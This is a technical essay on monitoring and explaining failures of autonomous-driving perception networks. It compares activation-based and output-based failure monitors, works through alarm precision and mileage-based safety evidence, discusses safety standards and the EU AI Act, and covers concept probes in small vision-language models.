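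A perfect novelty detector can also reject correct outputs. In one experiment, doubling the brightness of some test images reduced a classifier's accuracy from 94 to 80 per cent. If the brighter images count as novel, the detector rejects all of them, including the 80 per cent that the classifier got right.

Advani and colleagues found a similar gap in driving. They scored how unusual LaneSegNet's bird's-eye-view activations were in each frame, and these novelty scores predicted bad lane maps with an AUROC of 0.729. A supervised monitor using the same activations reached 0.773. For VAD, a network that plans a vehicle's path from camera images, the novelty scores reached only 0.500 and 0.526, which is about chance.

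### LaneSegNet with and without its activations

Most studies of failure monitors ask whether the activations predict failure. In their preprint, Advani and colleagues also ask whether the activations add anything to what the system already reports. A gain of this kind is the incremental value of the activations. In the notation of information theory, if *Z* is the failure label, **o** the visible state and outputs, and **h** the activations, the quantity of interest is

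I(*Z*; **h** | **o**) = H(*Z* | **o**) − H(*Z* | **o**, **h**)

The information that activations add about failure is the uncertainty about failure when only the outputs are known, minus the uncertainty when the activations are known too. Advani and colleagues trained one monitor on the outputs and another on the outputs plus the activations, then compared their AUROC on the same frames. They didn't estimate the added information in bits.

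The LaneSegNet monitors were tested on 4,439 validation frames. A frame counted as a failure if the average error of its matched lanes was above 0.5 metres. The average across all frames was also about 0.5 metres, so many of the failures were unremarkable. The best monitor that used only activations had an AUROC of 0.780.

For comparison, the researchers described each predicted lane map with 167 numbers, such as the network's confidence, the length and curvature of the lanes, how steady their width was, and whether two predicted lanes nearly coincided. A monitor trained on these numbers reached 0.825 without access to the activations. This is plausible because a lane that has a kink or keeps changing width is suspicious regardless of what the network computed internally.

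Adding the activations to this monitor lowered its AUROC to 0.811. The researchers recalculated the change on 2,000 random resamples of the validation data, keeping related frames together. The 95 per cent interval was −0.035 to +0.008, which includes zero, so the drop could be due to chance. When they repeated the training with five random starting points, the average change was +0.006, with an interval of −0.016 to +0.027.

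Combining the two monitors' final scores raised the AUROC by 0.007, again with an interval that included zero. If the vehicle rejected the 40 per cent of frames with the highest risk scores, 23.5 per cent of the remaining frames would be failures with the output monitor and 22.9 per cent with the combined score.

### The planner and the circularity objection

For VAD, the first definition of failure was a planned path that averaged more than 2 metres from the human driver's path over the next three seconds. A monitor trained on the planner's 512 internal planning activations had an AUROC of 0.868. A monitor given only 24 numbers, which described the vehicle's own motion, the driving command (such as "turn left") and VAD's planned path, reached 0.924. A monitor given both sets of numbers reached 0.917.

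This comparison may be circular. The label measures the distance between the planned path and the human's path, so a monitor that receives the planned path already has one of the two things being compared. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other definitions of failure. Two of these depend on where other road users would be and where the road ended, information the output monitor never received.

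| Definition of failure | Activations | State and outputs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 2 m from the human's path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Over 1 m to one side after three seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Heading off by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
| Touches the road boundary when the human's path does not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

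The activations did not bring a statistically clear improvement in any of these tests. For the distance to other road users, the researchers compared only the two separate monitors, which were practically tied. The last two rows address most of the objection, but the planned path is still used to calculate those labels. The circularity might not matter to an engineer who only wants good alarms, since the planned path will also be available on the road.

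The high figures for heading are also misleading, because the monitors had mostly learned to tell turns from straight driving. Wrong headings are rare on straight roads and common in turns, and the driving command alone predicted them with an AUROC of 0.795. On sharply curved paths, where most of the heading failures occurred, every monitor performed close to chance.

### How far the null result reaches

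LaneSegNet computes its lanes from its bird's-eye-view activations, so by the data-processing inequality, the lanes can't contain more information about failure than the activations do. The output monitor still outscores the activation monitor, 0.825 to 0.780, so its advantage must come from the information being easier to use. LaneSegNet's last layers have already converted the activations into lanes with a length and a width, and a small monitor working from pooled activations can't easily repeat that conversion.

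This also limits what the audit can rule out. Advani and colleagues averaged the bird's-eye-view activations over a grid of only two by two cells, so a fault confined to a few metres of road could have disappeared in the average. They used small monitors and say that more elaborate ones might do better. They tested two models, and the planner ran on recorded drives, so its plans had no effect on what happened next. The interval for the five training runs includes zero, but it is also compatible with an increase in AUROC of almost 0.03, so it doesn't rule out a gain.

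In all four of Keser and Knoll's comparisons, their monitor, which used activations from four blocks, had a higher AUROC than one that used the detector's confidence scores. This at first seems to contradict the audit. The difference was large on KITTI (0.912 against 0.854 for DETR, and 0.842 against 0.735 for Faster R-CNN), but under 0.02 for both detectors on BDD100K, a larger and more varied driving dataset. On BDD100K, activations from the last block alone did slightly worse than the confidence scores.

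But confidence scores are only a small part of what a detector reports, so Keser and Knoll's comparison doesn't show whether activations would still help a monitor that also received the positions, sizes and overlaps of the boxes. In the audit, whether activations seemed necessary could depend on the baseline. For one definition of failure, which also counted collisions, VAD's activations gave an AUROC of 0.844. This was higher than the result from the vehicle's motion and the command (0.753) or from the planned path and the command (0.815), but lower than the result from motion, path and command together (0.900).

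In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained monitors on the internal activations of four planners to predict collisions. Adding the planners' own predictions of where other road users would go relative to the planned path improved the AUROC significantly. A simple rule that checked whether the predicted paths overlapped was precise when they did, but it could not rank the many cases in which they didn't. So the planners' outputs seem most useful when a monitor learns how to weigh them.

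An engineer should probably start with a monitor trained on all of the system's outputs, and add activations only if they improve the monitor's predictions on the same frames. A carmaker can also build an output-only monitor for a supplier's detector when it can't access the detector's activations.

### Missed people in familiar and unfamiliar images

A detector that overlooks a pedestrian leaves no box for an output monitor to examine. One solution is to compare the detector with a second network. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, paired the detector YOLOv8 with DINO, a general-purpose image network that learned from images without labels. They froze both and trained a monitor to convert each network's activations into a list of 64 numbers. The monitor's score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

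s = (**e**₁ · **e**₂) / (‖**e**₁‖ ‖**e**₂‖)

The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The monitor learned to produce a high cosine for images where YOLOv8 found every person and a low one for images where it missed someone. Two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always nearly at right angles, so an unfamiliar input should produce a low cosine and trigger an alarm by default.

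The researchers set the monitor's threshold so that 5 per cent of good images would raise a false alarm. They then took the images the monitor accepted and measured what share of the people in them YOLOv8 detected. The familiar images came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and the unfamiliar ones came from COCO-O, which contains sketches, cartoons, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and photographs taken in bad weather.

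| Images | Without a monitor (%) | With the monitor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 64.3 | 84.5 |
| COCO-O, bad weather | 66.1 | 71.4 |
| COCO-O, average of six kinds | 29.1 | 34.2 |

The percentages rise because the monitor rejected many of the images in which YOLOv8 had missed someone, not because YOLOv8 found more people. A vehicle would still need another way to handle the rejected images.

On the familiar photographs, supervision made a large difference. The monitor's AUROC was 0.929, while three novelty detectors working from YOLOv8's activations scored between 0.525 and 0.543. Novelty detection could help little there, because nothing about the photographs was novel. A supervised monitor that used only DINO's activations raised the share of people found to just 69.1 per cent, so labels alone weren't enough. The angle contributed little. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with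 an ordinary classifier, the result was 83.7 per cent on COCO and unchanged on COCO-O.

Much of this advantage disappeared on the unfamiliar images. The monitor still had the best average, at 34.2 per cent against 32.8 for the best novelty detector, but novelty detectors did better on sketches and handmade objects. The monitor's AUROC fell only to 0.803, so it could still rank the images reasonably well. The threshold, set on familiar images and left unchanged, may have been a poor fit for the unfamiliar ones. Even in the images the monitor accepted, YOLOv8 missed about two-thirds of the people. The paper's conclusion gives the figure as 85 per cent for unfamiliar images as well, which contradicts its results.

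None of the monitors in this comparison was trained on YOLOv8's boxes and confidence scores, so the comparison can't show how much the activations added to those outputs. For example, a confidence score just below the cut-off for a half-hidden person might already have been a good warning.

### How often is an alarm right?

Suppose a detector fails on 1 per cent of frames. A monitor catches 90 per cent of these failures and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of the good frames. In 10,000 frames there are 100 failures and 9,900 good frames:

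| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 90 | 10 |
| Good frame | 990 | 8,910 |

The monitor raises 1,080 alarms and is right in 90 of them, or about 8 per cent. In general, if π is the share of frames that are failures, *r* the share of failures that the monitor catches and *f* the share of good frames that it flags, then

share of alarms that are right = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

This monitor flags 10 per cent of good frames, so at ten frames per second it raises about one alarm every second. For half of its alarms to be right, it would have to flag fewer than 1 per cent of good frames.

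AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it ignores how common failures are. Benchmarks with a high share of failures can also hide it. In the VAD test that also counted collisions, 31 per cent of frames were failures, and at that rate 80 per cent of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Xiong and colleagues report a difference in the same direction. With the threshold set to catch half of all collisions, between 46.5 and 63.1 per cent of their monitor's alarms were correct on recorded drives, depending on the planner, compared with 95 per cent in simulated emergencies, where half of the cases were collisions.

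The engineer could require two alarms in a row. If successive frames were independent, the monitor would catch 81 per cent of failures and flag 1 per cent of good frames, and about 45 per cent of its alarms would be correct. The real improvement would be smaller because successive frames from a moving car look nearly identical, so whatever causes a false alarm in one frame will often cause another in the next.

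### What an engineer learns from an alarm

An alarm means that a frame resembles others on which the model failed, and this can be enough to prevent an accident. Xiong and colleagues connected their monitor to a rule that braked the car to a standstill when the predicted risk was high. In the simulated emergencies, the rule cut the collision rate of the UniAD planner from 63.9 to 23.7 per cent, although nobody had worked out why UniAD's plans were bad. Braking suited those scenarios because they all had an obstacle in or entering the car's path. With 8 per cent of alarms correct, a car that stopped at every alarm on an ordinary road would endanger the traffic behind it.

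The alarm doesn't identify the cause. If the crosswalk detector misses a person on a dark road away from any crosswalk, it may have relied on the painted stripes or the street lamp. A monitor with a perfect AUROC would flag the frame in either case. Keser and Knoll identified the detector blocks their monitor weighted most, which differed between the two datasets. This narrows down where in the detector the signal came from, but it doesn't show what was wrong with the scene.

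The right remedy depends on the cause. If the detector relies on crosswalks, the engineer should add training images of people crossing elsewhere. If it can't pick out people in poor light, she may need night images or an infrared camera. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, argue for this reason that a black-box monitor leaves the problem of interpretability unsolved. Their monitor learns readable rules from the driving conditions, without using activations. One rule might be that perception is reliable in clear weather on a city street by day with a certain image contrast. Such rules help engineers decide where a vehicle may drive, which also matters when they argue that it is safe. But the rules describe the circumstances of a failure rather than its cause, so a rule about night could hide a dependence on crosswalks if most of the night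 images lacked them. Other researchers look for readable causes in concepts found in the activations.

If engineers have already labelled some kinds of failure, a monitor can suggest a specific response. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) did this for a robot that reads industrial gauges. They trained one model on successful recordings and another on known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge, and treated anything that fitted neither model as an anomaly. After a known failure, the robot noted the gauge and returned to it later. If a blurred, distant view caused an anomaly, the robot zoomed in. On only 135 test videos, and at the best of three thresholds, the method classified about 91 per cent of each group correctly. At the next threshold, it detected 77 per cent of the anomalies.

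Ho and colleagues added the third category because nobody can train a robot on every failure it will meet. A monitor's ability to catch unfamiliar failures is also the hardest thing to test in advance. A supervised monitor learns from past failures, and a novelty detector reacts only to unusual activations, so both could miss the person on the dark road. If the object detector's early layers fail to distinguish her from the background, its activations will be much like those for an empty road, a familiar scene that it normally gets right. A second network such as DINO might still register her, unless it has the same blind spot.

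## Why do safety engineers ask for more than accurate prediction?

If a carmaker's failure monitor ranks frames well and its cars rarely crash, the company could reasonably ask why anyone needs to know how the detector works. Some of safety engineers' answers are reasons to explain the network, and others are reasons to gather better evidence that it is safe. Such evidence could include a low measured miss rate for pedestrians at night. An explanation would identify what the detector responds to when it finds those pedestrians.

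### Failures too rare to count

Suppose a vehicle fails with probability *p* in each kilometre, independently of every other kilometre. The chance of driving *n* kilometres without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect record, Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, sets this chance to 5 per cent:

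(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a vehicle drives *n* kilometres without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n* per kilometre, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the vehicle fails less than once in 100 million kilometres, an engineer therefore needs about 300 million kilometres without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and she needs about 470 million kilometres in total.

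Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Showing that self-driving cars match that rate would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, complains that Kalra and Paddock ignore two aerospace studies of the problem from almost a quarter of a century earlier.

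Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, about the distance that looked impossible in 2016. Over that distance, they had 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had in the same areas, a reduction of 95 per cent. This implies about three such crashes instead of 58. The cars also had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93.

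These are the company's own calculations, but others have found similar results. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. It also found a crash rate 4 per cent above the human rate in Austin, though the sample was small. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles that found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes. None of these comparisons required interpreting the embeddings in Waymo's encoder.

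The evidence on deaths is weaker. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* points out that Waymo hasn't driven far enough to analyse fatal crashes separately. The rule of three can't be used to bound the death rate, because the record includes at least one death. The tucson.com article *Data* recounts that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Whether that counts as a failure of the Waymo car depends on how failure is defined.

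In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to the same mailing list, Koopman (2025) gives further reasons not to rely on mileage. Every software update and every change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience. The human crash rate varies with many factors and is hard to determine, so companies have an incentive to choose a baseline that makes their vehicles look safer. A good overall rate can also hide a transfer of risk from one group of people to another. Waymo itself relies on a safety case before releasing a version of its software, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for the roads where it will drive. It uses its crash record as a check afterwards.

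None of this shows that an explanation would do better. Knowing which concepts a detector uses doesn't change the 3/*n* bound, but it can help an engineer choose which conditions to test. Suppose one pedestrian encounter in 10,000 involves a person in the dark, away from any crosswalk, and she wants to show that the detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 of these people. She needs 3,000 such encounters without a miss, which would take about 30 million pedestrian encounters in ordinary driving. She could instead stage all 3,000 in a simulator or on a test track.

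The engineer does have to know to stage this scene, but she could learn that from accident statistics or common sense as well as from insight into the detector. The rarity of failures is therefore a good argument against relying on mileage alone, but a weaker one for looking inside the network.

### Shortcuts that pass the test

A test can also mislead when failures are common enough to measure. Suppose the crosswalk detector relies entirely on painted stripes, and one in 1,000 pedestrians in the test images is away from a crosswalk. The detector misses these people but still finds 99.9 per cent of pedestrians. In a town where one pedestrian in 20 crosses away from a crosswalk, it would miss 5 per cent. More test images from the original streets wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimate more precise for the same mixture of scenes.

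*Concept-based Models*, a post from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a network that had learned to report named properties of birds in photographs, such as bill shape. When researchers removed the bill or even the whole head from a picture, the network still reported properties of the bill with high confidence. It had apparently learned to infer the bill from other parts of the picture that usually appeared with it. Fraunhofer IKS notes that measuring accuracy on data similar to the training images usually doesn't reveal this problem, which can cause errors in the rare cases where the features occur separately.

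The researchers exposed this shortcut by editing the picture and looking at the output, without needing the network's activations. An engineer could test for a crosswalk shortcut the same way, by erasing the stripes. Critics of explanation requirements can fairly reply that shortcuts call for harder tests.

But somebody had to think of removing the bill, and a street scene contains many things that might accompany pedestrians, such as lamps, shop awnings, parked bicycles or the colour of the paving. An engineer can erase the cues she suspects, but to find one that nobody suspects, she needs either a very varied set of test scenes or a method that finds what the network responds to without a list of candidates. This argument for looking inside the network still holds despite the reply, provided that such methods find cues that ordinary testing would have missed.

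### Errors that every car shares

Engineers have long distinguished random faults from systematic ones. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes how ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, makes this distinction for hardware. Random faults appear during a car's working life, for example as parts age, while systematic faults arise in design, development or manufacture.

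A detector's mistakes are systematic. If its weights lead it to miss a person in a certain image, it will miss her every time it processes that image, and so will every car with the same weights. This undermines redundancy, one of the simplest safety measures. If two computers break down independently, each on one trip in 1,000, both break down on only one trip in a million. A second copy of the detector gives no such protection, because it misses the same person.

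A systematic fault can affect a whole fleet at once. In May 2026, according to *Data*, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites. Federal data showed no incident in Phoenix related to freeway construction, so Waymo would not have found this weakness from its crash statistics for the city.

Engineers often fix a detector without knowing why it failed. They collect frames like those on which it failed, add them to the training data, retrain and test again. If the detector misses people on dark roads away from crosswalks, training it on many pictures of such people would probably make it rely less on both crosswalk stripes and street lamps, whichever was responsible for the misses.

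A wrong guess about the cause can leave the fault in place. Suppose the engineer concludes that darkness is the problem and adds thousands of night images, nearly all taken at crosswalks. The detector improves on new images of the same kind, so the repair seems to have worked, but the detector still uses the crosswalk shortcut and may rely on it more than before. Atakishiyev and colleagues also cite an earlier warning by Salay and colleagues that training is unstable and the same data can produce different results from one run to the next. Retraining could therefore introduce a new fault even if it removes the old one.

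An engineer can repair a classifier without knowing why it failed, but she can't tell how far the repair extends beyond the examples she tested. Often she can describe the cause she needs in terms of the scene, such as "the classification depends on the stripes". She can establish this by changing images, without tracing it through individual neurons.

### Blind spots and independent sensors

If a monitor shares the detector's blind spots, engineers usually add redundancy. A car can carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and a person reflects lidar's laser light about as well in the dark as at noon.

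How much this helps depends on whether the sensors fail together. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss one person in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss one person in a million. But suppose all the misses occur in difficult scenes, which make up one encounter in 100, and each system misses one person in ten there. The share that both miss is then

1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

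This is a hundred times as many as we would expect if the misses were independent, although each system's own miss rate is unchanged. Even this figure holds only if the systems fail independently within the difficult scenes. If both learned from labels that omitted people lying on the road, they might miss exactly the same people.

Engineers can measure joint failures instead of explaining them. To show that both systems miss the same person in fewer than one in a million encounters, they need about 3 million encounters without a joint miss, which a large fleet could collect. But a car doesn't log a pedestrian whom none of its sensors detected. Unless there is a collision, engineers learn of the miss only if someone finds the pedestrian in the recordings or if they staged the encounter and knew where she would be.

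Engineers benefit from having a reason to expect two perception systems to fail independently. The best reason may come from the sensors, since lidar, for example, works in darkness, and it may require no insight into the networks that process their data. Such reasons are harder to find when two networks share training data or a component, and knowing what each network responds to would then help. Independent sensors considerably weaken the argument from blind spots, but only to the extent that engineers can show that the sensors are independent.

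### Reasons for investigators and drivers

Kuznietsov and colleagues write that explanations could help developers debug a model, regulators audit it, and courts determine who was responsible for an accident. Atakishiyev and colleagues add the driver who must take over from an automated system, usually within a few seconds.

The case for explaining a detector's output is weakest for the driver. A clear alarm may help someone who has three seconds to brake, but an explanation of what the detector responded to would probably take too long to read. Investigators have months to study a crash. After the Tempe crash, they found that the system's design did not account for jaywalking. To check whether the detector had also learned to depend on crosswalks, they could have rerun it on the recorded scene with crosswalk stripes added to the road.

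An audit might need even less access to the network. Kuznietsov and colleagues cite research showing that detectors more often missed pedestrians who were children or had darker skin. An auditor can discover this by comparing miss rates across labelled groups. The comparison would also reveal the kind of risk transfer that worries Koopman, but it wouldn't explain why the detector misses these people more often.

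Explanations of individual decisions have a further problem, which medical researchers have debated. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current methods are unlikely to give doctors what they want from them when deciding about a particular patient. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises the objection that users often can't judge whether an explanation is sensible for the case in front of them, so they fall back on unwarranted intuition.

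Cinà and colleagues reply that this objection applies mainly to certain kinds of data. If a program bases its warning on a patient's body mass index and glucose level, a doctor can consider whether those are good reasons. But in an image, individual pixels have no meaning of their own. When a method highlights a region containing a kidney, the doctor doesn't know whether the program recognised the kidney or something else in that region. The reply therefore answers the objection for health records but not for camera images. A supervisor who sees a pedestrian highlighted could assume that the detector had recognised a person when it had only recognised the stripes on the road under her feet.

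Ghassemi does see a use for explanations in auditing and monitoring systems to catch flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on one of her talks. An engineer who looks for a pattern across hundreds of failures can check any conclusion on new images, but a driver or doctor has to decide about a single case immediately.

### Can validated reliability replace explanation?

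In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) makes a philosophical case against requiring explanations. He describes an older ideal of explanation from expert systems, which based recommendations on a model of cause and effect in the field and on principles for applying it. He argues that medicine itself often can't meet this standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it worked. London thinks demonstrated accuracy can matter more than an account of how a system reaches its results when knowledge of causes is incomplete.

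In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) questions whether interpretability is a clear goal. She sees it as a means to ends such as detecting discrimination, which people can often pursue more directly. Ghassemi and colleagues likewise caution against requiring explainability for clinical use, and they recommend thorough validation.

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* raises a practical objection to requiring explanations. It notes that a substantial share of the AI-based medical devices authorised in the United States already use black-box models. Requiring explanations for these would currently mean adding a second model to explain the first one's outputs after the fact. The second model might give a plausible reason that doesn't match how the first model produced its output.

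Cinà and colleagues answer that developers can validate a model thoroughly and still ask why it works. An explanation might reveal that a model is clinically implausible before anyone spends money on a trial. They also dispute the comparison with drugs, arguing that hospitals let only trained specialists operate radiography machines because these machines can fail in ways a user has to understand.

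The comparison with aspirin has another weakness when applied to driving. Aspirin is always the same molecule, so evidence about it accumulates. A detector may change with each update, and its maker may move it to a city with different roads. London's argument holds only if someone has validated the system for the use in question. Such validation is plausible for injury crashes in cities where a large fleet has already driven, but much less so for deaths or for a new version on its first day.

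Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also distrusts explanations added afterwards, but concludes that people should use models they can understand from the start. She argues that a perfectly matching explanation would make the original model unnecessary, and that any other explanation is wrong for some inputs. She denies that understandable models must be less accurate. Her case is much easier to make for records with a few dozen meaningful entries than for a camera image made up of 150,000 numbers.

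Many automotive researchers also consider opacity an obstacle. Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that opacity makes it harder for an examiner to trust that a model is operating as expected. Kuznietsov and colleagues went further in 2024, writing that black-box systems could not currently be certified for safety and that explainable AI was essential. Waymo's commercial service is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, since its cars carry passengers using neural networks that no one has fully explained. It is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that opacity makes assurance slower and less certain.

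The strongest arguments for explanation are that a network may rely on shortcuts nobody suspects and that engineers need to know how far a repair extends. In both cases, engineers have to predict behaviour in scenes unlike those they tested, and they can't do that by running a larger test of the same kind. A similar argument applies when they need to show that two systems fail independently, but only if the systems' physical differences don't already establish this. None of these arguments justifies a general rule that a network must explain every output.

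### What the standards and the law require

The main standards for road vehicles require evidence of safety and largely leave the method to the developer. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, it grades risks from A to D and pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that it was not written for software that learns from data. A detector with a crosswalk shortcut, for example, can be hazardous even though none of its components has broken.

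ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise because a function isn't good enough for the situation. It requires numerical acceptance criteria or validation targets for each hazard, but Kuznietsov and colleagues found no specific guidance in it for designing AI functions. ISO filled part of this gap in December 2024 with ISO/PAS 8800, which deals with AI in road vehicles. Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. The standard requires a safety case that addresses a long list of topics, but it sets no pass mark for performance on the road.

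Aviation comes closest to requiring explanations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* in 2024. The guidance includes explainability objectives, some for the engineers who develop and investigate a system and others for the people who use it. Applicants can use it when seeking approval, but it is not legally binding.

| Document | Evidence of safety | Explanation of the model |
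|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Controlled design and testing against malfunctions | No specific duty for neural networks |
| ISO 21448 | Acceptable risk from insufficient functions, against numerical criteria | No specific duty for neural networks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An argument, with evidence, that the AI components are safe | No single required method |
| UL 4600 | A safety case covering the listed topics | No single required method |
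| EASA guidance | Assurance of the data, training and resulting model | Objectives for developers and users |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, accuracy and robustness | Enough transparency to interpret and use the output |

The last row refers to the European Union's general law on AI. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations deploying them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. A supplier might meet much of this duty with clear instructions that state the system's known limits and its accuracy under different conditions. The article does not require anyone to identify the concepts encoded in a network's activations. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, but it concerns uses such as hiring and credit, not pedestrian detection.

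The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Even then, the duties will not apply directly to most cars. Article 2(2) of the Act exempts products covered by certain older safety laws from nearly all of its provisions, and those laws include the EU's rules for approving new types of motor vehicle and its rules on civil aviation. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts future rules under these laws. The vehicle approval rules could therefore still impose a transparency duty on a car's pedestrian detector, in a form the Commission decides.

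## How can one test whether a model encodes and uses a named concept?

If an engineer suspects that the crosswalk detector responds to painted stripes rather than people, she can name both concepts and test for each. The easiest tests show only whether the detector encodes a concept, while more demanding ones also show whether it uses the concept.

### Probes on counterfactual images

Counterfactual images differ in only one concept, so a pedestrian probe trained on them can't rely on the crosswalk, the lamp or the weather.

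The pedestrian images with which Theodoridis and colleagues tested small vision-language models were one of eight such sets. The researchers made two sets for each of four kinds of concept in the simulator CARLA:

| Kind of concept | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | A pedestrian or none | A traffic barrel or none |
| Count | Zero to four pedestrians | Zero to four barrels |
| Spatial relation | A truck's left or right blinker is on | A pedestrian is on the left or right side of the road |
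| Orientation | A pedestrian walks left or right | A bicycle moves left or right |

The study covered five models, one of them in two training versions. All had fewer than 4 billion weights, since the computers in vehicles can't run larger models. Each model has a vision encoder that processes the image and a language model that produces the answer. A projector between them converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. The researchers trained linear probes on every layer of all three parts, separately for each distance.

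Guessing gives an accuracy of 50 per cent on a yes-or-no concept, but only 20 per cent on a count from zero to four. To make the results comparable, the researchers rescaled each accuracy *a* to

*a*′ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

where *c* is the accuracy of guessing. Guessing then scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1, so an accuracy of 75 per cent on a yes-or-no concept becomes 0.5.

Probes detected a pedestrian or a barrel almost perfectly up to 20 metres away, but less well from 30 metres onwards. At 30 metres, the pedestrian covered 49 by 92 pixels of an image 1,920 pixels wide, and the barrel 34 by 43. Most of the loss occurred in the vision encoder. The language model made up for some of it, perhaps because it also receives the question, which specifies what to look for. In the model Ovis2.5, the rescaled accuracy for a pedestrian at 50 metres rose by 32 per cent between the language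 model's first and last layers.

The pattern was different for the truck's blinkers. When the researchers averaged the vision encoder's activations over the whole image, probes could hardly tell left from right. Within one or two middle layers of the language model, the rescaled accuracy at short distances jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent. The encoder's output already contained this information in the layout of the image patches. When the researchers averaged the left and right parts of the image separately, probes on Ovis2.5's vision encoder reached about 85 per cent at 5 metres. From 20 metres onwards, too little of this layout information remained for the language model to recover the answer.

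Orientation was the hardest concept. At 5 metres, the layout in some vision encoders partly revealed the pedestrian's direction, but no language model converted it into a form that a linear probe could decode well. At the final layer, the probes' accuracy was between 60.5 and 66.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

These figures come from 50 test images per class, so each is uncertain by several percentage points. The simulated images also have simpler textures than real ones. The researchers therefore applied the 5-metre pedestrian probes to photographs from nuScenes, a collection of recordings from real drives. Depending on the model, the probes correctly identified whether a pedestrian was present in 81.5 to 97.6 per cent of 168 photographs, and the number of pedestrians in 61.5 to 90.4 per cent of 52 photographs. The blinker result was tested only in simulation because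 there were no comparable photographs.

### Perceptual and cognitive failure

Theodoridis and colleagues also asked the models about the images, for example which of the truck's blinkers was on. They compared the answers with the results of new probes, which used only the activations that the model converts into scores for each possible next word in a single linear step. Information that isn't linearly encoded in these activations can't affect the answer, so a failed probe is stronger evidence here than in an earlier layer.

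When the model answers wrongly, the researchers call the error a perceptual failure if the concept is not linearly encoded at this point, and a cognitive failure if it is. The table gives some results for the shortest distance in each set. Guessing would score 50 per cent on all these questions.

| Model and question | Model's answers (%) | Probe (%) | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5, truck's blinker | 100.0 | 100.0 | No failure |
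| InternVL3.5, truck's blinker | 50.0 | 99.9 | Cognitive failure |
| DriveFusionQA, pedestrian's side of the road | 63.0 | 99.0 | Cognitive failure |
| VST-RL, bicycle's direction | 38.0 | 87.0 | Mainly cognitive failure |
| Qwen3-VL, pedestrian's direction | 45.0 | 60.5 | Mainly perceptual failure |

DriveFusionQA's developers trained it for driving, and VST-RL's trained theirs for spatial reasoning, but both models still had cognitive failures.

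Probes do explain something about the model in this case. The images differed only in the blinker, so the probe could not have relied on any other difference. Comparing the probe's results with InternVL3.5's answers then showed that the model encoded the blinker information at its last layer but did not use it in its answers. A probe score alone would have supported neither conclusion. A better vision encoder is therefore unlikely to fix InternVL3.5's blinker problem, but more training in connecting images with words might. For the pedestrian's direction, engineers would have to improve the information that reaches the last layer.

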